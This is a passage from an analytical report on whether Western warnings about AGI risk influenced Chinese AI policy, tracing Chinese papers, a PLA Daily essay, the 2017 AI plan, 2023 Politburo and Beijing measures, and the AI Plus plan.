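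*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's policy journal in June 2021, nearly two years before the pause letter. Gao is the last of its seven authors. The paper begins with the claim that humanity may face major security risks in the AGI era. It traces them to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. It proposes assessing an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour.

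Their reference list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. Tegmark, a physicist, later helped to organise the pause letter. The Chinese authors may also have taken vocabulary from Bostrom. He used "motivation selection" for methods that give a superintelligence safe goals from the outset, and they recommend 动机选择, the same phrase in Chinese. They also avoid the usual ambiguity about general-purpose AI by writing 强人工智能 ("strong AI") and adding "AGI" in brackets.

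Gao's team was also writing to inform policy. The Academy of Engineering, which advises the state, funded the work as part of a consulting project on how China should develop AI that is safe, "independent and controllable", a phrase that usually refers to reducing reliance on foreign technology. Gao had briefed the Politburo, and his paper drew on Bostrom, so it clearly meets the standard for citation by an adviser.

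The paper isn't enough to support the critics' claim, though, because the team took up the danger of AGI and the methods of controlling it. The abstract's recommendations cover interpretable models, technical standards, human values, international cooperation and the training of specialists. The abstract doesn't mention a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's book discusses at length. An adviser who had read the book could have passed that idea on privately, but this paper is no evidence that anyone did.

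The reference list includes the 2018 bill in the US Congress to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and a Chinese survey of American strategy and institutions for AI security. So the scientists who were reading Bostrom also knew that the US government had begun to treat AI as a matter of national security. If Gao ever told leaders that AGI had strategic value, he could have learned it from Congress rather than from Bostrom.

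Some of his colleagues had their own reasons to be interested in AGI. Huang Tiejun, the sixth author, asked in a Chinese newspaper in January 2015 whether people could build a "super brain", and in 2017 published a paper on imitating the brain as a route to AGI. A scientist who already wants to build something may cite foreign warnings to show that it matters.

Gao briefed the Politburo in 2018 and published the paper in 2021, so he may not have read Bostrom by the time of the briefing.

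### Think tanks and the ministries they advise

The think tanks that Sheehan singled out as influential on AI rules include CAICT and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which published Stuart Russell's case for a pause. The scholars whose contributions Sheehan considered notable include Xue Lan and Liang Zheng, both of Tsinghua. Russell signed the pause letter, the institute published his views, and ministries read its reports, so Western warnings have a short and plausible path to those ministries.

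Xue also chaired an expert committee attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms stating that humans should keep control over AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. Bostrom raised a similar concern about control, so this official document may reflect his warnings.

The norms' resemblance to Western warnings is weak evidence of influence, because Chinese officials had long wanted control for their own reasons. According to Sheehan, China's AI rules aim first to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially its control of information. When Xi asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, he may have meant that AI should obey its operators, that it should obey the Party, or that China should not depend on foreigners for it. The norms cite no Western source, and a committee could have written the same sentence without reading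 one. They also address safety, not strategic advantage, so even a closer resemblance would not show that Beijing had learned AGI was worth racing for.

Commentary on the strategic essays would be more revealing. Duff found that one state-backed think tank had discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, so its staff had read an argument that leading Americans regard superintelligence as a matter of national survival. This doesn't show that they agreed with it or told anyone in government about it, and think tanks discuss many foreign proposals that officials ignore.

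### An army newspaper cites Hinton

Military academics came closest to what the critics describe. On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a full-page essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military awards.

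In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They argue that AGI would speed up scientific and technological progress and make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. Striking first would then be the best defence, they say, which would raise the risk of war. They want the military to treat AGI as a priority in future operations, and they end by urging readers to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". The essay spells out 通用人工智能 once and then uses the English letters "AGI". An editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, so Rong and Hu were probably not writing about chatbots.

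A strategist who had been alerted to the value of AGI might write this way, and the paper does cite Western warnings. It quotes Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and adds that some research teams doubt whether people could supervise a superintelligent AI. It also repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that machines with a command of language could manipulate people into pulling the trigger themselves.

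But Rong and Hu use these warnings as reasons for caution. They mention Hinton just after asking whether anyone should give a machine the authority to fire, and Harari when considering whether AI could control the will to fight. When they argue that AGI would transform warfare, they name no Western writer on AI risk. They mention none of the four essays that Duff studied, although *Situational Awareness* had been out for seven months. Their claim that AGI would speed up research resembles Aschenbrenner's, but the idea is decades old and they could have found it in many places.

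In their essay, two professors at the army's top academy credit Cornell University with a study in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and a Hoover Institution wargaming centre wrote it, but it was posted on a preprint website that Cornell hosts, and journalists often made the same mistake. The essay's English translator points out that *PLA Daily* does too. The professors therefore probably learned of the study from news coverage, at first or second hand, which makes the press a more credible route to military advisers than it would otherwise seem.

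*PLA Daily* is an official newspaper whose editors check that articles suit the Party and the army, but this was a signed essay in a discussion column, not a statement of doctrine. The essay counts as citation by an adviser, and its argument about surprise strikes is not quite an official echo. The editor who wrote the afterword was less excited than the authors, observing that whenever people think they have completed 90 per cent of the journey to general AI, they find they have barely passed 10 per cent.

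The essay does not seem to have started a trend. According to the translator, PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical matters such as procurement, command systems and deploying DeepSeek's models, with no visible follow-up on the essay's themes of lost control and failing deterrence.

### The reasons military writers usually give

Other military texts suggest that the essay was unusual. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. It found that the writers expected AI to change four areas of warfare: battlefield awareness, command decisions, unmanned weapons, and operations to influence how people think. AGI was not one of them. The writers did worry about loss of human control and unintended escalation,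 but they raised these alongside biased data and malfunctions, as ordinary concerns about new military equipment.

When PLA writers explain why the army must hurry to adopt AI, they usually give reasons other than warnings about catastrophic risk. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), for example, appeared in a series in the navy's newspaper. The series was meant to help sailors understand Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress and "intelligent warfare", the PLA's term for war fought with AI. Xi had called in that report for faster development of unmanned intelligent combat forces, so the series presented intelligent warfare as a response to Xi.

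Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, instead called military AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Any army with a stronger rival might see that opportunity in a new technology, so he would not have needed Bostrom to point it out.

Foreign wars are another reason. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* describes a *PLA Daily* commentary that urged the army to adopt AI faster. The commentary called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran the first in which a military had integrated AI into the whole cycle of operations. In Bostrom's terms, a working system in a real war is an idea hazard as well as an attention hazard.

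These examples are also evidence against the idea that Chinese military writers habitually hide foreign influences. The commentary credited an American campaign with showing what AI could do, and Rong and Hu quoted Hinton and Harari by name. If Western warnings had persuaded many officers that AGI was worth racing for, some of them could have said so in print.

### The security services

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, is a plausible channel but the hardest to assess. Its staff follow American strategic debates as part of their work, and it oversees a large think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which publishes on foreign affairs. Aschenbrenner's essay would be an obvious one for its analysts to summarise.

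But an intelligence service may not have reported everything it should have noticed, and its reports to the leadership are secret. It writes its public messages for citizens, and they may have little in common with those reports. The argument that the warnings reached officials in this ministry rests on the texts being available and on a reasonable guess about the ministry's work.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has left a clearer public record. Sheehan notes that it co-signed the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. But those rules deal with online content and don't show what the ministry thinks about AGI.

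### Why the record is thin

None of these texts attributes a Chinese decision to a Western warning. Gao's co-authored paper and the *PLA Daily* essay are good evidence that advisers cited the warnings. The evidence that official documents echoed them is weak, and the possible echoes concern human control. Critics who say that warnings about AGI caused Beijing to race need the highest grade of evidence, but the available evidence is one or two grades lower.

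Part of the explanation is secrecy. Sheehan found that even rules on news apps and delivery riders, which the regulator publishes in draft for comment, were mostly drafted behind closed doors. The Politburo releases short summaries of its meetings but no transcripts. Outsiders therefore have to infer motives from published texts, whose writers choose which reasons to give their audience. A Chinese official has a strong incentive to present an idea as following from Xi's instructions, whatever its origin. Conversely, a writer may quote Hinton because he is famous, despite having reached the same conclusion years earlier.

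Another part of the explanation is that few outsiders have looked. The *PLA Daily* essay was a full-page article by a well-known military scholar, and anyone could read it online. Yet the first English translation took a year to appear, on a specialist blog, and it was partial and contained errors. Similar texts may exist in Chinese journals that no foreign researcher has searched with this question in mind. There is plenty to search. For a single study of the army's use of AI, RAND (2026) compiled more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated academic journals.

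The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, regularly publishes its editors' picks from Chinese-language technology news. None of the 29 items in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), most of them from that spring and summer, concerns AGI or Western writing about AI risk. They cover chips, funding, robots, industrial plans and a court ruling on layoffs. This suggests that AGI warnings were not dominating Chinese technology news, but the editors may have left out such coverage because they choose items for foreign readers who want to know about competition and supply chains.

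### What the silence can show

How much the missing evidence should count against the critics depends on how likely a real influence was to leave a public trace that researchers would find. Suppose someone initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the warnings changed Beijing's view of AGI's strategic value, and that a trace could appear only if they did. If researchers would have found a trace of a real influence six times out of ten, finding none should lower the estimate to about 29 per cent. If they would have found one only two times out of ten, the estimate should fall to about 44 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why reasonable people can disagree about how much the missing evidence matters.

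The higher figure seems closer to the truth for a broad change of opinion among scientists, regulators and military academics. They publish a great deal and cite foreigners freely, and Sheehan traced much smaller influences than this would have been. Western warnings are therefore unlikely to have caused a widespread and openly discussed turn towards AGI as a strategic prize. The lower figure is more realistic for a private briefing to a few leaders, or a decision inside the defence establishment. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, acknowledged that he had no view into the defence sector.

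The silence in the available record does not prove that the warnings had no effect, either. Officials may have picked up the claim that AGI would be powerful from newspapers and colleagues, without remembering where they first heard it or citing a source. Even full access to the archives might not settle the matter, because minutes of meetings rarely record why the participants came in with the beliefs they had.

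Sheehan got his strongest evidence by asking the people who had advised on the rules, and a researcher could in principle ask Gao's co-authors or retired officers the same questions. But anyone who said that an American essay had changed the army's plans would be taking a much greater risk than an adviser who explains how a magazine article helped delivery workers, because the adviser's story reflects well on the government.

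## What turned Chinese policy toward general AI in 2017 and 2023?

In July 2017 two Chinese professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times anonymously that a computer's victories at the board game Go had played a role in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had just released. That plan and the Politburo's sentence about 通用人工智能 (general AI) nearly six years later are the two clear turning points. If Western warnings changed Chinese policy, they probably did so at one of them.

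### The shock of AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. According to Quartz, people in 2014 had not expected a machine to play this well for another decade. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) reported that two professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America into the space race, and that it made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once.

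By the standard of Sheehan's cases, this is the strongest kind of evidence, because people involved credit an event with a decision. Nobody in a comparable position has said the same of a Western warning. But the evidence comes from two unnamed professors who said that the defeats played a role, and later writers overstated it. Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) turned their remarks into a claim that the matches led China to declare a race with America. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that AlphaGo taught China that AI would decide future economic and military superiority and that China was behind. The Belfer Center at Harvard traced the whole effort to Xi Jinping's personal reaction, citing a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. But Lee's own description of the "Sputnik Moment", in a passage published by the Asia Society, is about the mood in Zhongguancun, the Beijing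 technology district where he had his office.

There is independent evidence that the matches got official attention. Ding found that the largest jump of 2016 in Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" came just after Lee Sedol's defeat. That April, officers and scholars from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Kania observed in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), published a few weeks before the plan, that the Chinese army usually learns from other countries' wars, but that this time a game had influenced its thinking.

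The officers at these meetings do not seem to have been thinking about AGI. As Kania pointed out, AlphaGo was a narrow system that could only play Go. The officers were interested in how it handled complex tactics, which suggested that a machine might one day help command troops. In Bostrom's terms, AlphaGo was an idea hazard, a demonstration that something is possible, and others soon followed it. By January 2018, a Go program from Tencent had beaten Ke Jie even though he began with a two-stone advantage.

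### Plans that were already under way

AlphaGo cannot have started China's AI policy, because some of that policy is older. In 2015 the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread digital technology through the economy. The government's first three-year AI plan appeared in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but its opening lines present it as a way to carry out the 2015 campaign (CSET, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). China's technology giants were also investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

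AI rose among the Chinese government's priorities between early 2016 and the summer of 2017. A five-year plan for emerging industries, released in 2016, put AI sixth among 69 tasks, below rural broadband and better radio and television networks. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to its list of 15 research megaprojects, which included quantum communication and neuroscience. That spring the premier mentioned AI in his annual work report for the first time. The State Council finished its own AI plan on 8 July. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain the megaproject, so if a Go match led to that decision, it was the one in Seoul.

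Planners also had domestic reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to the economic strategy of the time, which called for new sources of growth and upgraded manufacturing. Some of the plan's English translators, in DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, thought China was focused on problems at home, such as health care costs in an ageing country and big-city traffic, with military modernisation as only one of several goals. Ding also considered economic benefit the main immediate motive.

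Rivalry between ministries may also have contributed. The 2016 plan put four agencies in charge of AI. The 2017 plan gave the lead to an office under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and left out the other three. One American researcher interpreted this as a bid by the ministry for control of AI. A ministry that wants control of a technology has good reason to call it strategic, regardless of what foreigners write about it.

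### What Chinese planners read from Washington

In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Chinese web searches for AI jumped again. CNAS's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an opinion article by Allen and Kania, argued that China's planners had borrowed from these reports. The parallels it listed were more long-term research money, cooperation between government and technology companies, training for specialists, and measures against social disruption.

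They inferred the borrowing from the resemblance, with no document or witness to confirm it. Any government that wanted an AI industry would include much of what is on the list. Ding thought American influence was a reasonable hypothesis but warned against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that other people interpret events as one would oneself.

The plan itself offers some evidence that its drafters were watching other governments. They wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security and were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies", so China had to seize the initiative. The foreign signal they explicitly cited was government policy. In November 2017 scholars from Tencent and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a book surveying the AI strategies of America, the European Union, Japan and Britain. They credited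 America with more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country and said its every move affected the fate of all humanity. Because the book came out after the plan, it shows what people near the ministries read that year but doesn't prove what the drafters had read by July.

Chinese military planners had an earlier American signal in 2014, when the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a programme to keep its lead over rivals through new technology, including AI. Ding reports that Chinese defence analysts followed it closely and that the military responded by putting more money into AI. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that the army's early thinking about AI in war relied on careful study of American initiatives. Chinese strategists feared a "generational gap" between their forces and America's. By "AI" she meant narrow AI, such as image recognition and drone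 swarms. The evidence that American policy spurred the Chinese army's interest in AI is fairly good, but it concerns weapons the Pentagon said it would build.

### Warnings before the plan

Some Western discussion of catastrophic AI risk had reached China by 2017. Musk and Gates had spoken at Boao, and Bostrom's and Shanahan's books were available in Chinese. Ding's figures suggest that few Chinese specialists took part in the discussion. More than 150 people attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI in California, and only one, Andrew Ng of Baidu, then worked for a Chinese institution. He left Baidu that March. The Future of Life Institute had funded 37 researchers on AI safety, none in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong.

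These figures measure only participation, and a planner in Beijing could have read *Superintelligence* without attending a meeting in California. But the earliest detailed Chinese discussion Ding mentions of the principles agreed at Asilomar is in the Tencent and CAICT book, published four months after the plan, where it accompanies a call for strong regulation.

One idea from this literature does seem to have reached the army in altered form. Kania describes military thinkers who expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which fighting becomes too fast for human commanders to follow. Shanahan's book has the same word in its title, but these thinkers did not use it to mean machines surpassing human intelligence.

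The risks listed in the plan are the most direct evidence of which warnings its drafters had taken in. The opening survey of China's situation names changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations and norms. The drafters wanted AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase Xi used before the Politburo the next year. American officials had also written about jobs at length in 2016, and Allen and Kania counted this among the similarities. Drafters who had been struck by Bostrom would probably have listed the loss of control over a superior machine, or the advantage that such a machine might give its owner. The advantage they wrote about was industrial. They wanted a "first-mover advantage" in AI development and world-leading firms. They set output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020,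 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030, but no target for a machine with human abilities.

### Did the 2017 plan announce a goal of AGI?

Some specialists think that China's 2017 AI plan turned its policy toward general AI. CSET states that China announced in the plan its intent to create "broadly capable artificial intelligence", also called AGI, and that leading scientists and institutions champion the goal. But Heide, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2023, argued that general systems had not been an explicit priority for Chinese policymakers, and that the plan and later documents rarely mention them.

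The plan does contain the phrase 通用人工智能 (AGI). In *Does China care about AGI?*, an article in his newsletter on Chinese technology, Chan (2026) counts one passing mention, which he translates as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". It comes near the end of the first of eight entries in a box of basic research topics. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the best-known English text, reproduces a translation that has "common AI" here, so its readers would not have noticed the mention of AGI.

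CSET's reading also rests on other passages. The drafters called for progress in brain-inspired computing, in machines that learn autonomously, and in "hybrid" intelligence whose powers of learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A scientist who wanted to build AGI could have applied for money under several of these goals, though the last concerns people and machines working together. The drafters asked for breakthroughs in machines that learn autonomously by 2025 and in brain-inspired and hybrid intelligence by 2030, but neither target mentions a machine that matches people at nearly all tasks.

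To test whether the ambition was genuine, CSET examined scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that could lead to AGI. The researchers were concentrated around Beijing, and foreign contributions supported their work but were not its main driver. The papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists were pursuing general AI before the open letters of 2023. They are weaker evidence about the plan, because scientists may pursue what interests them under whatever heading gets funded. Heide's description fits the text of the plan better than CSET's, which fits what some laboratories did next.

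If CSET is right, Beijing had adopted the goal of general AI by July 2017, and later warnings can at most have strengthened it. The critics would then have to show that earlier warnings influenced Beijing, although almost no Chinese specialists attended the meetings in those years and the plan's list of risks shows no obvious influence from Bostrom. If Heide is right, the state turned to general AI in 2023, when the warnings were much louder and Chinese newspapers were reporting them. That timing would fit the critics' argument better, although other events at the time might also explain the shift.

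### Seven months before a sentence

The Politburo first promoted 通用人工智能 (general AI) on 28 April 2023, when it also called for an "innovation ecosystem" to support the technology. Several events since the previous autumn might have prompted this.

| Date | Event | Distance from the Politburo meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | America restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Over six months before |
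| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Five months before |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter | Five weeks before |
| April 2023 | China's internet regulator publishes draft rules on chatbots | Earlier the same month |
| **28 April 2023** | **The Politburo calls for attention to general AI** | |
| Following weeks | Beijing's city government issues two documents on general AI | Weeks after |
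| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement | Over four weeks after |

The extinction statement cannot have influenced the Politburo's sentence. The pause letter could have, since Chinese newspapers covered it within two weeks. But five weeks is a short time for a subject to get from a foreign petition into a Politburo readout. Deepfakes took more than a year to get from the state press into the civil code. The State Council's plan came 16 months after the Go match in Seoul, although a whole plan takes longer to write than a sentence.

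By the time the Politburo discussed general AI in April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for five months and the internet regulator had already drafted rules on chatbots in response. The Politburo therefore very likely had ChatGPT in mind. The letter, itself a response to the same kind of system, may also have made the subject seem more urgent.

### What each cause should have left in the texts

Dates cannot fully separate these causes, but the wording of the documents helps somewhat. Officials alarmed by the warnings would probably write about losing control of AI. Officials who learned from the warnings that AGI was strategically valuable, as critics fear, would write about decisive power and the danger of coming second. If ChatGPT prompted the change, the documents should discuss large models, training data, computing power and support for companies. If chip controls did, the documents should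 express worry about a shortage of computing power.

The Politburo's sentence is too short to reveal much about what prompted it. Its call for an "innovation ecosystem" is the language of industrial policy, which best fits a response to ChatGPT. The clause on preventing risks could be a response to the pause letter, but it may be only the caution that usually accompanies a call for growth, since officials had already been told in the 2017 plan to "minimize risk" while developing AI vigorously.

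Like the *Economic Daily*, *People's Daily* explained the phrase to its readers. An article quoted by Chan contrasted general AI with "specialised" AI that can perform only set tasks. According to the article, a general system can combine text, images and speech, draw inferences as a person would, recall relevant experience when given a new task, and solve the problem creatively.

Chan concludes that the Politburo meant something close to "general-purpose AI", not AGI as Americans understand it. The article gives him good grounds, since the system it describes, which handles text, images and speech and copes with unfamiliar tasks, is roughly what AI companies were selling or promising in the spring of 2023. But its writer adds that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能), the term Gao Wen's team used for AGI when it cited Bostrom in 2021. So the official explanation is more ambitious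 than Chan allows, at least in its vocabulary. Even so, the passage he quotes describes a machine that thinks flexibly, and nothing in it suggests that the machine might improve itself, escape control or make one country dominant.

The *PLA Daily* essay of January 2025 is evidence that the subject was not too sensitive for a Party newspaper, which could otherwise explain that silence. The essay openly discussed an adversary's "AGI surprise strike" in the army's own paper, though it appeared nearly two years later and the limits may have changed in between.

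### What the city of Beijing did

Beijing's municipal government, which Heide describes as leading the implementation of the new policy, published the fullest texts of 2023. The city is home to many of China's leading AI companies and laboratories, and to much of the research CSET had found. Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, the city government issued a set of measures to promote general AI and a plan for an industry partnership. Heide's analysis groups their contents under four priorities.

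The first was computing power, a need the city called "urgent". It planned to join Alibaba's cloud division with a local supercomputing centre, subsidise and pool their capacity, and bring in more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. The second was training data, for which it announced a partnership of nine initial members, a trading platform and a scheme to crowdsource labelling. The third was research on algorithms, including reasoning, systems that act on their own, and other possible routes to general AI.

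Safety was the fourth. The city wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models. Models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the power to sway public opinion on a large scale, would have to pass a security assessment. The city also favoured more research on 人类意图对齐 ("intent alignment"), or getting an AI system to do what people intend.

| Possible cause | What the wording should stress | What the 2023 texts contain |
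| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings, read as danger | Loss of human control, catastrophe, limits on development | A general call to prevent risks; support for research on intent alignment |
| Warnings, read as a promise of power | A decisive lead, the cost of coming second | Nothing in the Politburo's sentence or among the city's four priorities |
| ChatGPT | Large models, data, companies, computing power | Most of the city's measures |
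| Chip controls | Scarce computing power and ways around the shortage | "Urgent" need; pooled and subsidised capacity |

Of all the phrases in these documents, "intent alignment" is the most likely to have come from the warnings. Worry about machines that pursue the wrong goals is central to Western writing on AI risk, and Heide calls research on this problem a critical pillar of safety work at some of the leading Western companies. But a Chinese official who borrowed the phrase may have taken it only from Western engineers. By 2023 companies also used alignment techniques to make chatbots follow instructions, and a city that wanted useful chatbots would want those techniques. If the phrase did come from the warnings, it supports the view that they encouraged caution, because the city took a safety measure from them.

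Chip controls had a clearer effect. Heide thought the shortage of computing power was hindering the new policy and that American restrictions had probably worsened the shortage. The texts support the idea that the controls shaped how Beijing went about building large models. They are weaker evidence of why Beijing wanted to build them, since any city that had decided to support large models would have needed a great deal of computing power.

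The measures look ordinary in other respects too. Chan found little difference between the city's plans for 通用人工智能 and Chinese plans for AI in general. Both offer money for computing, data, models and applications, and neither predicts a radical transformation of society. Heide, by contrast, described a clear local and national shift towards the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were developing. Both views can be right if officials had changed their minds about which technology to support but not about its purpose. In 2017 the State Council's drafters had placed their hopes in several fields, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired chips and virtual reality. By May 2023 large models had become the main priority. The release of a working product that people all over the world had tried is enough to explain that change.

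### How far the wording can be trusted

The test cannot separate the pause letter's influence from ChatGPT's on the choice of technology, because the letter was also about large models. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, so an official who took it as a guide to what was worth having would have concluded that he should build large models, and might have written the same documents that Beijing did. The test can still separate the two on motive, because the letter's distinctive themes, such as nonhuman minds replacing people, are missing from those documents.

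Officials may also have had motives they did not publish. The Politburo could have discussed strategic dominance in private and released a sentence about innovation. But the city documents were instructions for spending money, so officials had to describe what they wanted in enough detail for companies and agencies to act on it. They asked for shared computing power, data and tests for chatbots. The speed of the city plans also suggests that some of the work had begun before the Politburo's statement. A city government would struggle to recruit nine data partners and arrange a computing partnership in a few weeks, starting from a single sentence, but it could easily have relabeled a draft based on five months of excitement over ChatGPT.

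In both 2017 and 2023, Chinese planning for AI was already under way, and it became more ambitious and more specific after an American company or its subsidiary showed the public a machine that did something new. The testimony for AlphaGo's influence is stronger, but ChatGPT's is better documented because the 2023 texts describe the kind of technology it represents. Warnings could have added to the urgency both times, but there is hardly any sign that they did in 2017, and in 2023 they seem to have mostly affected safety research.

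The critics could still argue that if fear of AGI helped create OpenAI, whose ChatGPT caught Beijing's attention, the people who spread that fear bear some responsibility for the result. Musk compared AI to weapons at Boao in March 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. But this argument is about what some worried people built, so it would apply even if no Chinese official had ever read a warning. It does not apply to those who only wrote books and signed letters.

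## Is the Chinese state pursuing AGI now?

Western warnings could have sped up a Chinese race to AGI only if there is a Chinese effort to build it. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and several say so. Local governments spend money in the name of AGI. The central government added AGI to the Five-Year Plan in March 2026 as something to explore, but most of its AI policy is about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use existing kinds of AI.

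### What would count as racing?

A state can fund AGI research, as many fund nuclear fusion, without racing to build AGI. If Beijing were racing, it would probably gather its best chips into a few very large clusters, because companies train the strongest models that way. It would also create a national project with its own leaders, budget and deadlines. China mobilised like this for the Mao-era "two bombs, one satellite" programme. In a debate it staged in April 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, ChinaTalk noted that Xi talks about such mobilisation in the abstract but has set up nothing like it for AGI.

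Chan suggested further tests in February 2026. A government in a hurry to build AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop Chinese laboratories from giving away their best models. He found Beijing doing none of these things.

Limits on chip imports are weaker evidence against a Chinese push for AGI than they seem, because a government that expected a long contest might impose them so that Chinese chipmakers keep their customers and Washington cannot cut off supplies at a bad moment. *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes a compromise in which Beijing allows some foreign chips for the most advanced work while Huawei and other Chinese firms catch up.

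### Beijing after DeepSeek

Up to early 2025, the evidence on policy favoured ChinaTalk's sceptic. After the Politburo's sentence on 通用人工智能 (general AI) in 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) offered funding for it. But the data centres the ministry wanted by 2025 needed only 1,024 graphics processors, the chips on which companies train AI, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also listed general AI alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

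DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Liang had told an interviewer the year before that "our destination is AGI". But the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies, among them Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang's meeting with Li reportedly concerned the annual government work report. The finished report promised wide use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers, but did not mention AGI.

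The Politburo held a study session on AI that April, nearly seven years after Gao Wen's lecture. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, translates Xi's instruction to the members as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed them. According to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. So the leadership again heard from a scientist who takes AGI seriously. But Chan points out that Xi did not mention AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, had recently said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

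DeepSeek's success made Beijing more confident in its AI companies, and Xi's language became more competitive. But the excitement mostly led to applications. According to ChinaTalk, products from WeChat to air conditioners soon had DeepSeek built in.

### The deadlines in "AI Plus"

The central government's deadlines for AI are for using it. In August 2025 it issued the "AI Plus" plan, with targets set out in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). More than 70 per cent of the relevant users should have taken up smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

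Arcesati regards these percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Nobody seems to be measuring them very strictly. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported on 1 December that AI penetration in key industries had passed 80 per cent, citing the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. A day later, Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026) quoted an MIIT official who put the rate of use among large manufacturers at just over 30 per cent. The two agencies are evidently counting different things, and officials may find it easy to declare the 2027 target met.

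The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless treats AI Plus as a plan for AGI. It argues that widespread use of AI and frontier research are parts of one policy, because use brings growth and political support while research gives the Party control of the technology. It says the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

The two halves probably support each other, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The Jamestown Foundation counts official texts as evidence of AGI ambitions even when they don't mention AGI. It says that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed such ambitions without using the term, and that his 2025 speech tacitly endorsed AGI. By that standard, almost any government plan to improve AI would count as evidence. None of the AI Plus targets sets a date for a machine that matches people at nearly all tasks.

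### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

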